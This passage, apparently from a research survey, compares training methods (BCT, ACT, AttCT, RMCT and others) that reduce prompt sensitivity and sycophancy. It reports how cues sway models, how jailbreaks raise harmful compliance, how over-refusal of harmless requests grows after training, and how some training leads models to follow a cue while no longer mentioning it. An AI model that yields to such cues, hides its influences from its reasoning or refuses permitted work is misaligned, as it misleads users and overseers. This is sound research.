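The 57% is less alarming given that 94% of parameters would show a conflict if signs were random across five wordings. Sadrieh also gives no comparable figure for different examples in the same wording, so it isn't clear that rewording causes more conflict than other variation in the training data.

Prompt-TIES, one of two merging methods in the thesis, replaces the plain average with three steps:

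1. For each wording, set the smallest 20% of gradient entries to zero.
2. For each parameter, add up the remaining entries from all wordings and take the sign of the total.
3. Average only the entries that have this sign, and use the result to update the parameter.

For a single parameter, the merged gradient is

$$g_{\text{merged}} = \frac{\sum_l \mathbf{1}[\mathrm{sgn}\,\hat{g}_l = s]\,\hat{g}_l}{\sum_l \mathbf{1}[\mathrm{sgn}\,\hat{g}_l = s]}, \qquad s = \mathrm{sgn}\Big(\sum_l \hat{g}_l\Big)$$

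where ĝ_l is the parameter's trimmed gradient for wording l, s is the sign of the total, and the bracket counts 1 when a wording's gradient has that sign. If three wordings give +0.6, +0.4 and −0.4, the plain average is 0.2 and the merged value is 0.5. The merge doesn't look for a change that suits all three wordings. It ignores the third one for this parameter. The other method, Prompt-DARE, drops a random 20% of entries instead of the smallest and scales up the rest.

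### Results on unseen tasks

Sadrieh trained four models on dozens of datasets with human-written instructions, then tested them on 11 datasets of tasks not seen in training. This test is harder than PAFT's because both the tasks and the wordings were new. The table gives the average score out of 100, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, and the per-example variance in brackets.

| Training | Llama 1B | Qwen 0.6B | Llama 8B | Qwen 8B |
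|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wording per dataset (the first) | 48.1 (0.149) | 52.1 (0.133) | 63.8 (0.036) | 58.5 (0.033) |
| Many wordings, shuffled | 52.2 (0.114) | 54.8 (0.124) | 65.8 (0.031) | 59.9 (0.033) |
| All wordings of an example in one batch | 50.4 (0.119) | 54.7 (0.111) | 64.0 (0.034) | 56.1 (0.034) |
| PPCL | 52.1 (0.124) | 51.1 (0.143) | 65.5 (0.022) | 56.9 (0.036) |
| CoIN | 51.0 (0.119) | 54.5 (0.130) | 64.3 (0.035) | 59.4 (0.030) |
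| Prompt-TIES | 50.0 (0.067) | 54.1 (0.056) | 64.3 (0.026) | 55.0 (0.034) |
| Prompt-DARE | 48.1 (0.063) | 54.0 (0.056) | 63.7 (0.029) | 54.6 (0.033) |

The third row is the closest comparison for the merging methods because it groups the training examples in the same way but averages the gradients. In the two small models, Prompt-TIES reduced the variance by 44% and 50% and lowered the average score by about half a point. Among the larger models, it reduced the variance by 23% in Llama and not at all in Qwen. Sadrieh trained the larger models with LoRA, which adjusts small added matrices instead of all the parameters, and suspects that merging these updates parameter by parameter doesn't work well. But the larger models differed from the small ones in both size and training method, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

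The near-halving of variance also depends on which examples are included. The variance in the table is calculated from examples where at least one wording scored 0.375 or more out of 1. When Sadrieh included only examples with at least one perfect answer, the reductions shrank to 25% and 35%. Some of the apparent stability therefore came from examples that the merged model never got fully right.

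Sadrieh also examined six questions about causes and effects, each in seven wordings. Llama 1B answered 20 of the 42 prompts correctly after shuffled training and 29 with Prompt-TIES. With Prompt-TIES, it gave the same answer to every wording of four questions, but one of those answers was wrong. It chose "They took some time apart" as the effect of a couple getting engaged. These six questions were the least stable after shuffled training, so almost any other model would have looked more stable on them.

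PPCL gave the lowest variance of any method on Llama 8B but the highest on both Qwen models. Its consistency mostly failed to carry over to new tasks. In Llama 1B, the divergence between wordings on new examples of the training tasks was 0.024 with PPCL and 0.032 with shuffled training. On unseen tasks PPCL lost this advantage, with a divergence of 0.088 compared with 0.084 for shuffled training. *Flip-Flop Consistency* reports a better result from training the model towards the majority answer across wordings, which improved agreement on prompt formats held out of training. However, transfer to new formats is narrower than transfer to new tasks, and the majority answer can be wrong.

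CoIN trains on representations taken at the end of the correct answer, and there it separated requests by content far better than any other method. At the end of the prompt, which matters more in use because the model has not yet seen an answer, its advantage was small in the Qwen models and absent in the Llama models. Sadrieh then applied the loss at the end of the prompt in the two small models. Separation there rose from 0.21 and 0.08 to 0.61 in both, but the variance did not improve, so the answers were no more stable, and average scores fell by 0.4 and 4.4 points.

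Shuffling many wordings gave the highest average score in three of the four models. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) tested the same four models with a slightly different set of instructions and instead favour batches that each contain only one wording, as in PAFT. How the wordings are batched probably matters less than using several of them. Even with several wordings, the gap between a model's best and worst wordings was 40% to 57% of its performance.

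### Ordinary fine-tuning can reduce sensitivity too

Fine-tuning with a single fixed instruction may also make answers more stable. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) trained Qwen3 models to judge whether a passage answers a search query. Each run used one instruction, which was either short or included a detailed definition of relevance. Choi then ranked passages with ten other instructions and calculated the standard deviation of the ranking score (0 to 1) across them.

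| Model size | Before training | Short instruction | Detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.091 | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| 4 billion | 0.033 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| 8 billion | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.019 |

In the two smaller models, ordinary fine-tuning cut sensitivity by 54% to 71%, even though the test instructions were new. The right control for a stability repair in models like these is therefore ordinary fine-tuning on the same task, not the model before fine-tuning.

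In the largest model, neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero, but the difference between the two training instructions was distinguishable (0.010, 95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.017) and had the same direction in all three training runs. A third instruction, also more detailed than the short one, gave almost the same result. Gemma-2-9B showed a smaller difference in the same direction, which could be due to chance, and Mistral-7B showed no such difference.

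Choi's measure compares averages, so it can miss instability on individual queries. Choi also tested models on the same task they were trained on. Sadrieh tested models on new tasks, where training on one wording usually gave less stable answers than training on several.

### The scoring method can change the verdict

Choi scored another task, judging whether a product matches a search, in two ways. In free generation, the model writes "Relevant" or "Irrelevant". In forced choice, the researcher takes whichever label the model gives the higher probability. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across ten instructions for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

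| Scoring | Before training | Trained with instruction 1 | Trained with instruction 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free generation | 0.0121 | 0.0141 | 0.0171 |
| Forced choice | 0.0136 | 0.0119 | 0.0138 |

Fine-tuning seems to have made the model more sensitive to rewording under free generation, but seems to have had little effect under forced choice. Average accuracy was almost the same under both methods, and the model wrote a valid label 99.8% of the time, so formatting errors don't explain the disagreement. Choi concludes that sensitivity depends partly on how researchers obtain and score the predictions.

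The differences are small, though, and Choi gives no confidence intervals for them. Unlike the passage-ranking test, this one also included the training instructions. The model trained with instruction 1 did best on that instruction, which by itself raises the standard deviation. Without instruction 1, the standard deviation of the average accuracies under free generation falls from about 0.012 to 0.008 instead of rising. For the model trained with instruction 10, it still rises when that instruction is left out, from about 0.012 to 0.015.

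The scoring method affects Sadrieh's results more. When the models ranked the possible answers instead of writing one, Prompt-TIES reduced per-example variance by only 11% in Llama 1B and 2% in Qwen 0.6B, compared with 44% and 50% for written answers. Sadrieh argues that ranking can hide sensitivity to wording, because the correct option only has to stay slightly ahead, and that capable models soon reach the maximum score. But these two models were far from the maximum, ranking the correct answer first only about half the time.

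Ranking does not always make a model look more stable. After shuffled training, Llama 8B had a variance of 0.031 for written answers and 0.154 for ranked ones, partly because ranking gives full credit or none, while word overlap gives partial credit. Hua and colleagues also found much more variation when they scored answers by likelihood. A developer should therefore test a repair with the kind of output that users will see, and use the same scoring before and after. If only written answers improve, the repair may have changed how the model produces an answer more than which answer it rates most likely.

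## Training a model to ignore inserted cues

When a user adds an opinion to a factual question, the model's answer to the question without the opinion is usually the better one, which gives consistency training a clear target. Two wordings of an instruction don't provide such an obvious target, because they are usually equally good.

### From a sensitivity test to training pairs

Suppose a user asks a multiple-choice question and adds "I think the answer is B". A sycophantic model tends to agree, even when B is wrong. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a common sensitivity test for this that varies only the user's stated preference. Each answer may look reasonable by itself, so finding the fault requires comparing them.

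Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, measure the effect of a cue as

$$\text{BRR} = P(\text{suggested wrong answer} \mid \text{cue}) - P(\text{same wrong answer} \mid \text{no cue})$$

GPT-3.5-Turbo chose the suggested wrong answer 35.5% of the time when the prompt included the user's opinion and 12.5% of the time when it didn't, so its biased reasoning rate (BRR) was 23 percentage points. Subtracting the second figure removes mistakes the model makes without the user's influence.

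Each test item is a matched pair of prompts, so it can also serve as a training example. The prompt with the cue is the input, and the model's own response to the plain prompt provides the target. The methods below differ mainly in which part of that response they train the model to match.

### Matching the answer

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced, matches the whole written answer. The model first answers the plain prompt x. Ordinary fine-tuning then teaches it to produce the same answer y to the cued prompt x′:

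$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}} = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x'), \qquad y \sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)$$

Here θ₀ is the original model and θ is the model in training. The answers come from θ₀ and stay fixed, so θ can't become consistent by giving every prompt the same useless reply.

The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on 10,000 such pairs, half of them with written reasoning, and on 10,000 general instructions. The user's suggestion pointed to a randomly chosen option, so it was sometimes right. The researchers used 64 rewordings of the suggestion and varied its position. They also trained a control model on its own answers to plain prompts.

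They tested the models on new question sets, with the trained cue and eight others. The table gives the biased reasoning rate in percentage points, averaged over eight training runs. For "Are you sure?" and the order of options, the rate is the share of answers that changed.

| Cue | Before training | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
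| Wrong answer inserted as the model's own | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Worked example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Black square beside a wrong answer, after examples where it marked right ones | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Examples that judge bets by their outcome | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| Irrelevant fact about a wrong answer | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Order of two options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
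| Average of the eight held-out cues | 43 | 38 | 27 |

BCT reduced the effect of the trained cue by 86% and the average effect of the held-out cues by 37%. About a third of each reduction also occurred in the control, so that part came from further training rather than the matched pairs. The rest of the reduction on held-out cues is transfer to new cue types, which few of the repairs in earlier sections achieved.

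The transfer was uneven, and similarity to the trained cue doesn't explain the pattern. The black square has little in common with a user's opinion, but its effect fell by 59%, while the effect of a wrong answer attributed to the model fell by only 26%. BCT did no better than the control at reducing the effect of option order. Chua and colleagues suggest this is because the prompt contains no cue text for the model to learn to ignore.

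Training with varied wordings of the suggestion reduced the average effect of the held-out cues by 37%, compared with 20% for a single wording and 12% for the control. A single wording therefore produced only about a third as much transfer beyond the control as varied wordings did.

Learning to ignore inserted cues did not make the model stable in general, as its answers still varied when the question itself was reworded. The researchers asked each question in ten wordings and measured the spread of the answers by their entropy, which is zero if all ten agree. The entropy was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits after either BCT or the control.

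After BCT, accuracy on plain prompts fell slightly, from 62.9% to 61.5%, about the same as in the control. Accuracy fell more, from 52.4% to 45.0%, on tasks that require the model to repeat a user's mistakes. The user's text should determine the answer in those tasks, so BCT had also weakened a legitimate use of that text.

### Matching internal activations

BCT trains only the output, so the user's opinion may still affect the model's internal processing. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tried to remove that effect directly.

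They first ran a test without any training. They recorded the internal activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, as it read a plain question. Then they gave it the version with the user's opinion and overwrote its activations with the recorded ones, at every layer and every position in the prompt. The model avoided the suggested wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% normally. Overwriting a single layer gave 65%. The opinion therefore acts largely through the model's representation of the prompt, and no single layer carries all of its effect.

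Activation consistency training (ACT) trains the model to produce the plain activations by itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\ell}\,\big\| h_{\theta,t,\ell}(x') - h_{\theta_0,t,\ell}(x) \big\|^2$$

Here h is the activation at token position t and layer ℓ. The average covers only the matching text at the end of the two prompts, because training on all positions made the model behave erratically. This text includes the whole question if the opinion comes before it, but little more than the end-of-message markers if the opinion comes last. Tokens before the opinion don't help because their activations are the same in both prompts, since a language model processes each token using only earlier ones.

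The researchers compared ACT with BCT and with fine-tuning on outdated answers, which GPT-3.5 had written for the original BCT study. They tested the models on new MMLU questions with the same kind of cue. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which each model avoided the suggested wrong answer, with accuracy on plain MMLU questions in brackets.

| Model | Before training | BCT | ACT | Outdated answers |
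|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 (61.0) | 61.7 (61.6) | 64.0 (58.6) | 61.8 (52.8) |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 (76.9) | 80.0 (78.7) | 82.4 (77.7) | 70.3 (77.3) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 (65.9) | 74.0 (66.0) | 73.3 (66.5) | 64.0 (65.3) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 (81.4) | 79.5 (82.3) | 80.1 (83.3) | 73.0 (79.7) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 (90.3) | 89.2 (89.1) | 86.7 (87.8) | 81.4 (66.4) |

ACT and BCT did about equally well on the Gemma models. On Gemma 2 2B, training with ACT achieved only about 40% of the improvement from overwriting the activations. Gemini had less room to improve. BCT raised its score by three points, while the gain from ACT was within the margin of error.

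The outdated answers harmed Gemini most, lowering its accuracy by 24 points. Irpan and colleagues see this as a reason to generate new targets from the model in training. Gemini also chose the suggested answer more often than before, but this doesn't show that it had become more sycophantic, because the score also counts ordinary mistakes that happen to match the suggestion. If errors fall evenly on the three wrong options, a model with 66.4% accuracy picks any one of them 11% of the time, compared with 3% for a model with 90.3% accuracy. That difference is larger than the 4.6-point drop in the score, so the outdated answers probably made Gemini less accurate rather than more sycophantic.

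Another baseline, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model to prefer its answer without the cue to its answer with the cue. DPO scored higher than any other method on the smallest model, at 72.0%, but it lowered Gemini's score from 86.0% to 73.0%, possibly because Gemini's two answers usually agreed already and the training pushed it away from good answers.

The methods differed more on jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in text meant to get around the model's refusals. Across two test sets, BCT lowered Gemini's average rate of harmful compliance from 57.5% to 5.7%, and ACT lowered it to 38.1%. But the share of harmless requests that Gemini answered fell from 93.8% to 75.5% with BCT and to 88.3% with ACT. The training data contained no harmless requests, and Irpan and colleagues expect adding some to reduce this over-refusal.

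The two methods also changed the model differently. In Gemma 3 4B, BCT moved the activations for the paired prompts further apart, while ACT barely reduced the BCT loss. A model can therefore give matching answers to the two prompts without processing them in the same way.

### Matching attention

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, match attention weights instead of activations. For each token, each of the model's many attention heads distributes a total weight of 1 over that token and the earlier ones. An opinion in the prompt can draw weight away from the question. Attention consistency training (AttCT) penalises the change:

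$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AttCT}} = \mathbb{E}_{\ell,h,t}\,\mathrm{JS}\big(A_{\ell,h,t}(x),\; A_{\ell,h,t}(x')\big)$$

A is the distribution of weights for head h at layer ℓ and token t, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which PPCL applies to output probabilities. The comparison covers the text that both prompts share.

The researchers trained five models of 4 to 27 billion parameters on 4,000 prompts with suggested answers. The first two columns show the percentage of the original biased reasoning rate that remained. The last column shows the percentage of answers that agreed with the user's view on 999 questions where the user had expressed one. A model that ignored the user's view would score 50%.

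| Training | Held-out prompts | MMLU | Agreement with the user's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| BCT | 78 | 95 | 79 |
| ACT | 4 | 3 | 80 |
| AttCT | 2 | 8.5 | 84 |

AttCT and ACT almost eliminated the effect of a suggested answer in exam questions, but the models still agreed with the user's view at least 80% of the time on average, so the repair was narrow by this test. The test may exaggerate the remaining fault, though, because some of the agreement may come from misreading the task. When Chua and colleagues tried questions from the same source, GPT-3.5 often said that it was choosing an option because the user held that view.

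BCT's average of 79% also combines very uneven results. BCT lowered agreement from 92% to 46% in Gemma 3 27B, but by five points or less in each of the other four models.

BCT did so badly on the first two tests that the comparison is hard to trust. In Gemma 3 4B, it left the biased reasoning rate on MMLU unchanged at 0.52, whereas Irpan and colleagues found a 12-point improvement with the same method on the same size of Gemma 3. Gautam and colleagues may have trained BCT too briefly or with unsuitable settings. Their results show that matching attention or activations can work very well, but they don't establish that matching answers works badly.

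The researchers also tested whether training Gemma 3 27B against one fault affects others. BCT on jailbreak prompts reduced the biased reasoning rate to 42% of its original level but did not reduce jailbreaks. BCT against frustrated replies, which the model gives after users repeatedly reject its answers, raised harmful compliance from 49% to 87%. They suggest that the model had learned to stay calm and keep engaging, which is the wrong response to a harmful request. Training can therefore do harm when its effects transfer to prompts that call for different behaviour.

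### Matching how often the model gives the suggested answer

BCT trains the model to match a whole answer generated from a prompt without the user's opinion, so the target never mentions that opinion. As a side effect, training penalises any reference to the cue, including a sentence such as "You suggested B, but the evidence favours C". A model could reduce its loss by no longer mentioning the opinion while still following it, which would make the influence harder to notice in its reasoning.

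Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, match only how often the model gives the suggested answer. Their method, rate matching consistency training (RMCT), samples many answers to each prompt and uses reinforcement learning with the reward

$$r_i = -(p_{\text{cue}} - p_{\text{plain}})(T_i - p_{\text{cue}})$$

T_i is 1 if answer i is the suggested one and 0 otherwise, and p_cue and p_plain are the shares of answers that match the suggestion with and without the cue. If these shares are 40% and 5%, each suggested answer gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21 and every other answer gets +0.14. When the shares are equal, all rewards are zero. The rest of the answer doesn't affect the reward, so the model can still discuss the user's opinion.

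The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on one cue, an argument for a wrong answer. They then tested the models on much harder questions, using that cue and five held-out ones. For the trained cue, BCT reduced switches to the suggested answer more than RMCT did. On the held-out cues, the two methods did equally well in Llama, but only RMCT reduced switches on average in gpt-oss. BCT failed there mainly because it made the model more likely to defend a wrong answer inserted as if it were the model's own.

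Among the answers that still switched, models trained with BCT mentioned the cue much less often, for both the trained cue and the held-out ones. A control that trained on two copies of the plain prompt did not have this effect, so the matching itself caused it. RMCT did not significantly reduce mentions of any held-out cue, though it did reduce mentions of the trained cue in gpt-oss. The original BCT study could not have shown this problem clearly, because GPT-3.5 mentioned the user's suggestion in only 4% of affected answers even before training.

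The test questions were so hard that the untrained models got only 11% to 13% right, and models that are mostly guessing may switch answers by chance. But switches towards the suggested answer were much more common than switches away from it, so chance cannot explain most of the effect.

RMCT needs fewer questions than BCT but more computation. It worked with 64 questions, while BCT needed at least 2,000. However, it sampled 128 answers to each version of each question, or 16,384 in all. RMCT also doesn't require a prompt without the cue. When the cue is the order of the options, BCT has no plain version to copy, because every prompt must list the options in some order. RMCT could pull the rates for different orders towards their average, although Imran and colleagues did not test this.

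### Correcting the model's own cued answers

BCT shows the model only good answers, which give it no practice at recovering once it has begun to follow the user. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, train on the answers that the model actually gives to cued prompts. A frozen copy of the original model reads the plain prompt and scores each token of such an answer. The penalty for token y_t is

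$$\delta_t = \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x', y_{<t}) - \log p_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x')$$

If the model in training gives "B" a probability of 0.8 after reading the user's opinion and the frozen copy gives it 0.1, the penalty is log 8, or about 2.1. The penalty is zero where the two agree. The model generates new answers as it changes, so the training keeps addressing its current mistakes.

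The researchers trained three models on 14,222 pairs of prompts and tested them on 2,000 new questions, with opinions phrased in 60 ways. On average, the models gave the suggested wrong answer 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after BCT and 8.1% after on-policy training. On-policy training reduced the biased reasoning rate by 76% to 85%, compared with 36% to 72% for BCT. The results are evidence that the training transfers to new questions and wordings, but not that it transfers to new types of cue, because every test cue was a statement in favour of an answer.

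The methods differed more in their side effects. BCT lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores on three general benchmarks by 15 to 35 points, while on-policy training kept them within about seven points of the original. This version of BCT seems to have left out the general instructions that Chua and colleagues mixed into their training data, which may explain part of the drop in scores. On-policy training took longer, about 48 hours for three runs, compared with 2.5 hours for six runs of BCT.

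Han and colleagues also report that models trained on-policy resisted about 99% of jailbreaks from an attacker trained against each model. The paper gives conflicting figures for BCT, 87% in the abstract and an average of about 95% in the results, so the size of on-policy training's advantage is unclear.

On-policy training, like BCT, probably discourages the model from mentioning the cue. The penalty discourages sentences about the user's opinion because a frozen copy of the model that has not seen the opinion gives them a low probability. The researchers measured how often answers changed, but not whether they mentioned the opinion.

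### When the plain answer is wrong

The main attraction of all these methods is that the model supplies its own targets, so developers don't need correct answers or human-written replies. They can also generate new targets whenever the model or their policy changes. The main limitation is that the model's answer to the plain prompt, which serves as the target, may be wrong.

The original BCT study often trained on wrong targets. On BIG-Bench Hard, one of its four sources of training questions, GPT-3.5's written reasoning led to the right answer only 58.6% of the time, so about four in ten targets from that source were wrong. When the user's random suggestion was right and the target was wrong, the training taught the model to reject a correct suggestion.

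For the jailbreak training, Irpan and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused when they were asked plainly, so that it would not learn to be consistently unsafe. Filtering factual questions this way would require knowing the right answers, and much of the method's appeal is that it doesn't need them. The problem is worse if the model already shows the fault without the cue. Africa and Mani give this as one explanation for why sycophancy increased in their planted-fault models.

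Another solution is to improve the prompt that produces the target. Han and colleagues gave the frozen copy a relevant safety fact, such as that children under two should not eat uncut cherry tomatoes, and trained the model to respond as if it had also received the fact. On new safety topics, this method worked better than ordinary fine-tuning in two of three models and equally well in the third. The method still depends on someone knowing which fact to add.

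Even with correct targets, the choice of cues can teach a model a new shortcut. In Han and colleagues' sycophancy data, the user's suggestion was always wrong. A suggestion chosen at random from four options would match the target 25% of the time, whatever the target is. Suggestions that are always wrong match it less often, at 12.5% for GPT-3.5 on Chua and colleagues' test questions. A model can therefore reduce its loss by treating a user's suggestion as evidence against that option. This shortcut would also raise the model's score on a test with only wrong suggestions.

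Ignoring the user completely is not ideal either. One of Han and colleagues' test prompts attributes a wrong answer to "a leading expert", and the model was right to ignore it because it could already answer correctly. When a model's own answer is uncertain, though, an expert's opinion is useful evidence. A selective repair would let the model keep using such evidence, but *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) reports that models trained with these methods follow cues less without learning which ones are reliable.

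## What repaired models still get wrong, and what remains inside them

Four methods train a model to match its answers (BCT), activations (ACT), attention (AttCT) or rate of suggested answers (RMCT) with and without a cue. The studies that introduced them used different models and data, and tested only cues that named a wrong answer. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* compares all four on the same questions, tests correct cues and new cue positions, and examines the repaired models' internals.

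### Four repairs trained on the same questions

The researchers repaired two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,213 multiple-choice questions. Each question came with a suggestion such as "I believe the answer is B", which was right for 239 of them. They then tested the models on 465 new questions, using the trained cue and five of the held-out cues from the original BCT study. The five included a wrong answer inserted as the model's own and an argument for a wrong option. The researchers wrote down their predictions before each experiment, and 14 of the 27 scored outcomes matched them, but they made the later predictions after seeing earlier results.

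The table shows the percentage of questions on which a wrong cue misled the model, out of those it answered correctly without the cue. The control trained on the same target answers as BCT, but without the cues.

| Training | Gemma, trained cue | Gemma, held-out cues | Llama, trained cue | Llama, held-out cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 54.6 | 55.5 | 42.1 |
| BCT | 11.6 | 42.1 | 35.0 | 42.1 |
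| ACT | 24.1 | 47.9 | 23.6 | 32.6 |
| AttCT | 25.7 | 48.6 | 27.4 | 34.8 |
| RMCT | 9.1 | 28.2 | 4.2 | 18.8 |
| Control | 23.7 | 57.4 | 59.2 | 54.5 |

Every method reduced the effect of the trained cue but helped less with the held-out cues. On Gemma, the control achieved two-thirds of BCT's reduction for the trained cue, so much of that repair came from further training on the model's own answers.

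BCT's average of 42.1% for held-out cues on Llama includes changes in opposite directions. The inserted answer worked 58% of the time, down from 75%, but the argument for a wrong option worked 74% of the time, up from 51%. The argument also became more effective on Gemma. One would expect this if a second cue replaced the first. But the control also made Llama more responsive to held-out cues on average, so ordinary further training may have caused the increase.

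RMCT transferred best, but its results on Gemma overstate the improvement. The repaired model had come to favor the letter D, choosing it for 54% of questions when no cue was given. A model that always answers D would look perfectly resistant on this test, because it would be right only when the answer is D, and a wrong cue would then have to name a letter the model never gives. When the researchers shifted the original Gemma's answers to similar letter frequencies without repairing it, the trained cue's success rate fell from 50% to 34%. Compared with models shifted in this way, RMCT reduced the effect of held-out cues by 19 points and BCT by 16, so most of RMCT's advantage disappeared. On Llama, RMCT kept a clear lead.

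### Correct cues lose their influence too

To test whether the repairs were selective, the researchers measured how much less a model follows wrong cues on questions it can answer, and how much less it follows correct cues on questions it gets wrong. They called a repair selective if the drop for correct cues was at most half the drop for wrong ones. No repair met this standard. In seven of the eight combinations of model and method, the drop for correct cues was 1.1 to 1.4 times the drop for wrong ones. For BCT on Llama it was 3.6 times, because that repair barely reduced how much the model followed wrong cues, averaged over cue positions.

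They also gave correct and wrong cues on the same questions, all of which the models got wrong without a cue. Before training, the models followed 58% to 66% of correct cues and 56% to 59% of wrong ones. Afterwards, they followed 5% to 24% of correct cues and 4% to 17% of wrong ones. So the original models hardly distinguished correct cues from wrong ones on these questions either, and training did not destroy much skill at judging them. In a companion study, *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) found that Gemma-2-2B chose the option a user named 71% of the time even when the user first said "I'm almost certainly wrong", compared with 14% without the cue.

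The repair still has a drawback, because it also makes the model less likely to follow correct cues. On a question the model would otherwise get wrong, following a correct cue fixes the mistake, while following a wrong one only replaces one wrong answer with another. The training data encouraged the model to ignore correct suggestions. Four in five suggestions were wrong, and on 144 of the 239 questions with a correct suggestion, BCT's target was Gemma's own answer, which disagreed with the suggestion.

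An obvious remedy is to choose targets that take the suggestion into account. One version treats it as evidence that is right with probability r and samples the target from

$$q(a) \propto p_0(a)\,L(a), \qquad L(a) = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } a \text{ is the suggested option} \\ \dfrac{1-r}{K-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where p₀ is the original model's probability for option a without the cue, and K is the number of options. If the model gives B a probability of 10%, and a user who is right 80% of the time suggests B, the target is B 57% of the time. Another version uses the correct answers to keep right targets, fix wrong ones when the suggestion is right, and discard the rest. Neither version was selective. On Gemma, ordinary BCT reduced the following of wrong cues by 30 points and of correct cues by 38. The reductions were 19 and 28 points with the probabilistic targets, and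 23 and 24 with the corrected ones. Both versions had mostly weakened the repair.

Training a model to resist pressure while still accepting good advice may be hard because giving in to pressure and accepting advice depend on many of the same mechanisms. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found that the two behaviours rely on overlapping neurons and attention heads, and that reducing one often reduced the other even when training aimed at both goals. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that open-weight models that adopted more of a user's wrong claims also adopted more correct ones, with a correlation of 0.90 across models and simple remedies.

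The loss can extend beyond suggested answers. Tang and Khanna (2026) studied two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*. In most examples, the system prompt (the operator's instructions) made agreeing with the user the model's goal, and the user then stated a false belief. Tang and Khanna count a response as deceptive if the model affirms a claim that it rejects when asked neutrally. One repair, essentially BCT, trained the model to answer these prompts as it answers the bare question. The table gives the results for one of the models, QwQ-32B.

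| Measure | Before training | BCT-style target | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers | 66.6% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Secrets kept, out of 30 | 27 | 2 | 28 |
| Harmless system-prompt instructions followed | 94.2% | 74.8% | 93.6% |
| Reasoning that mentions the user | 99.8% | 34% | 99.4% |
| Agreement with a user who is right | 91.5% | 76.3% | 77.0% |

The BCT-style repair almost eliminated deception, but the model also began to ignore legitimate instructions and reveal secrets, a failure Tang and Khanna call context blindness. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge barely changed, because those tests have no system prompt to ignore.

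The PACT method makes two changes. The target reasoning opens by briefly acknowledging the pressure and deciding to answer on the merits, and the training data also include harmless uses of the system prompt. With only the acknowledgement, the model resumed mentioning the user in its reasoning but kept just 9 of the 30 secrets. With only the harmless examples, it kept 26 but mentioned the user in only 40% of its reasoning. Each change therefore mainly restored the behaviour it demonstrated.

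PACT made QwQ less likely to accept suggestions from users even when they were right. On questions the model could not answer alone, its acceptance of correct suggestions fell from 82% to 30%, and its acceptance of false ones fell from 58% to 4%. The original model probably had some ability to tell correct suggestions from false ones on these questions, since it accepted correct ones much more often, but Tang and Khanna defend the result on the grounds that the model cannot do so.

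### The repair fades when the cue moves

In the four-method comparison, every training cue came before the question. The researchers then placed the same cues at four positions in 400 new questions. The table shows the percentage reduction in how often a wrong cue worked. A negative figure means the cue worked more often after the repair.

| Model and method | Before the question | Just before the options | Just after the options | End of the prompt |
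|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 95.1 | 88.5 | 40.3 | 18.0 |
| Gemma, ACT | 92.0 | 79.1 | 12.7 | 9.3 |
| Gemma, AttCT | 91.2 | 78.4 | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| Gemma, RMCT | 92.4 | 91.8 | 54.2 | 38.2 |
| Llama, BCT | 72.0 | 45.5 | −15.2 | −20.7 |
| Llama, ACT | 92.5 | 69.8 | 9.5 | 7.1 |
| Llama, AttCT | 92.0 | 66.5 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Llama, RMCT | 97.3 | 92.3 | 74.7 | 61.5 |

When the cue came at the end of the prompt, ACT and AttCT removed less than a tenth of its effect. Gemma repaired with ACT still followed about 80% of wrong cues in that position. A user who asks a question and then adds "I think the answer is B" would still sway these models almost as easily as before the repair.

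Jia and Liang's repair for distractor sentences also failed when the sentence moved, but their test changed the fake answers too. Here position seems to be the main cause, and new wordings made little difference. Cues after the options were stronger to begin with, but among cues of similar original strength, ACT on Llama still removed 82% of the effect before the options and only 17% after them. A likely explanation for ACT and AttCT is that training corrected only how the model processes a question after reading a cue, which doesn't help when the cue comes last.

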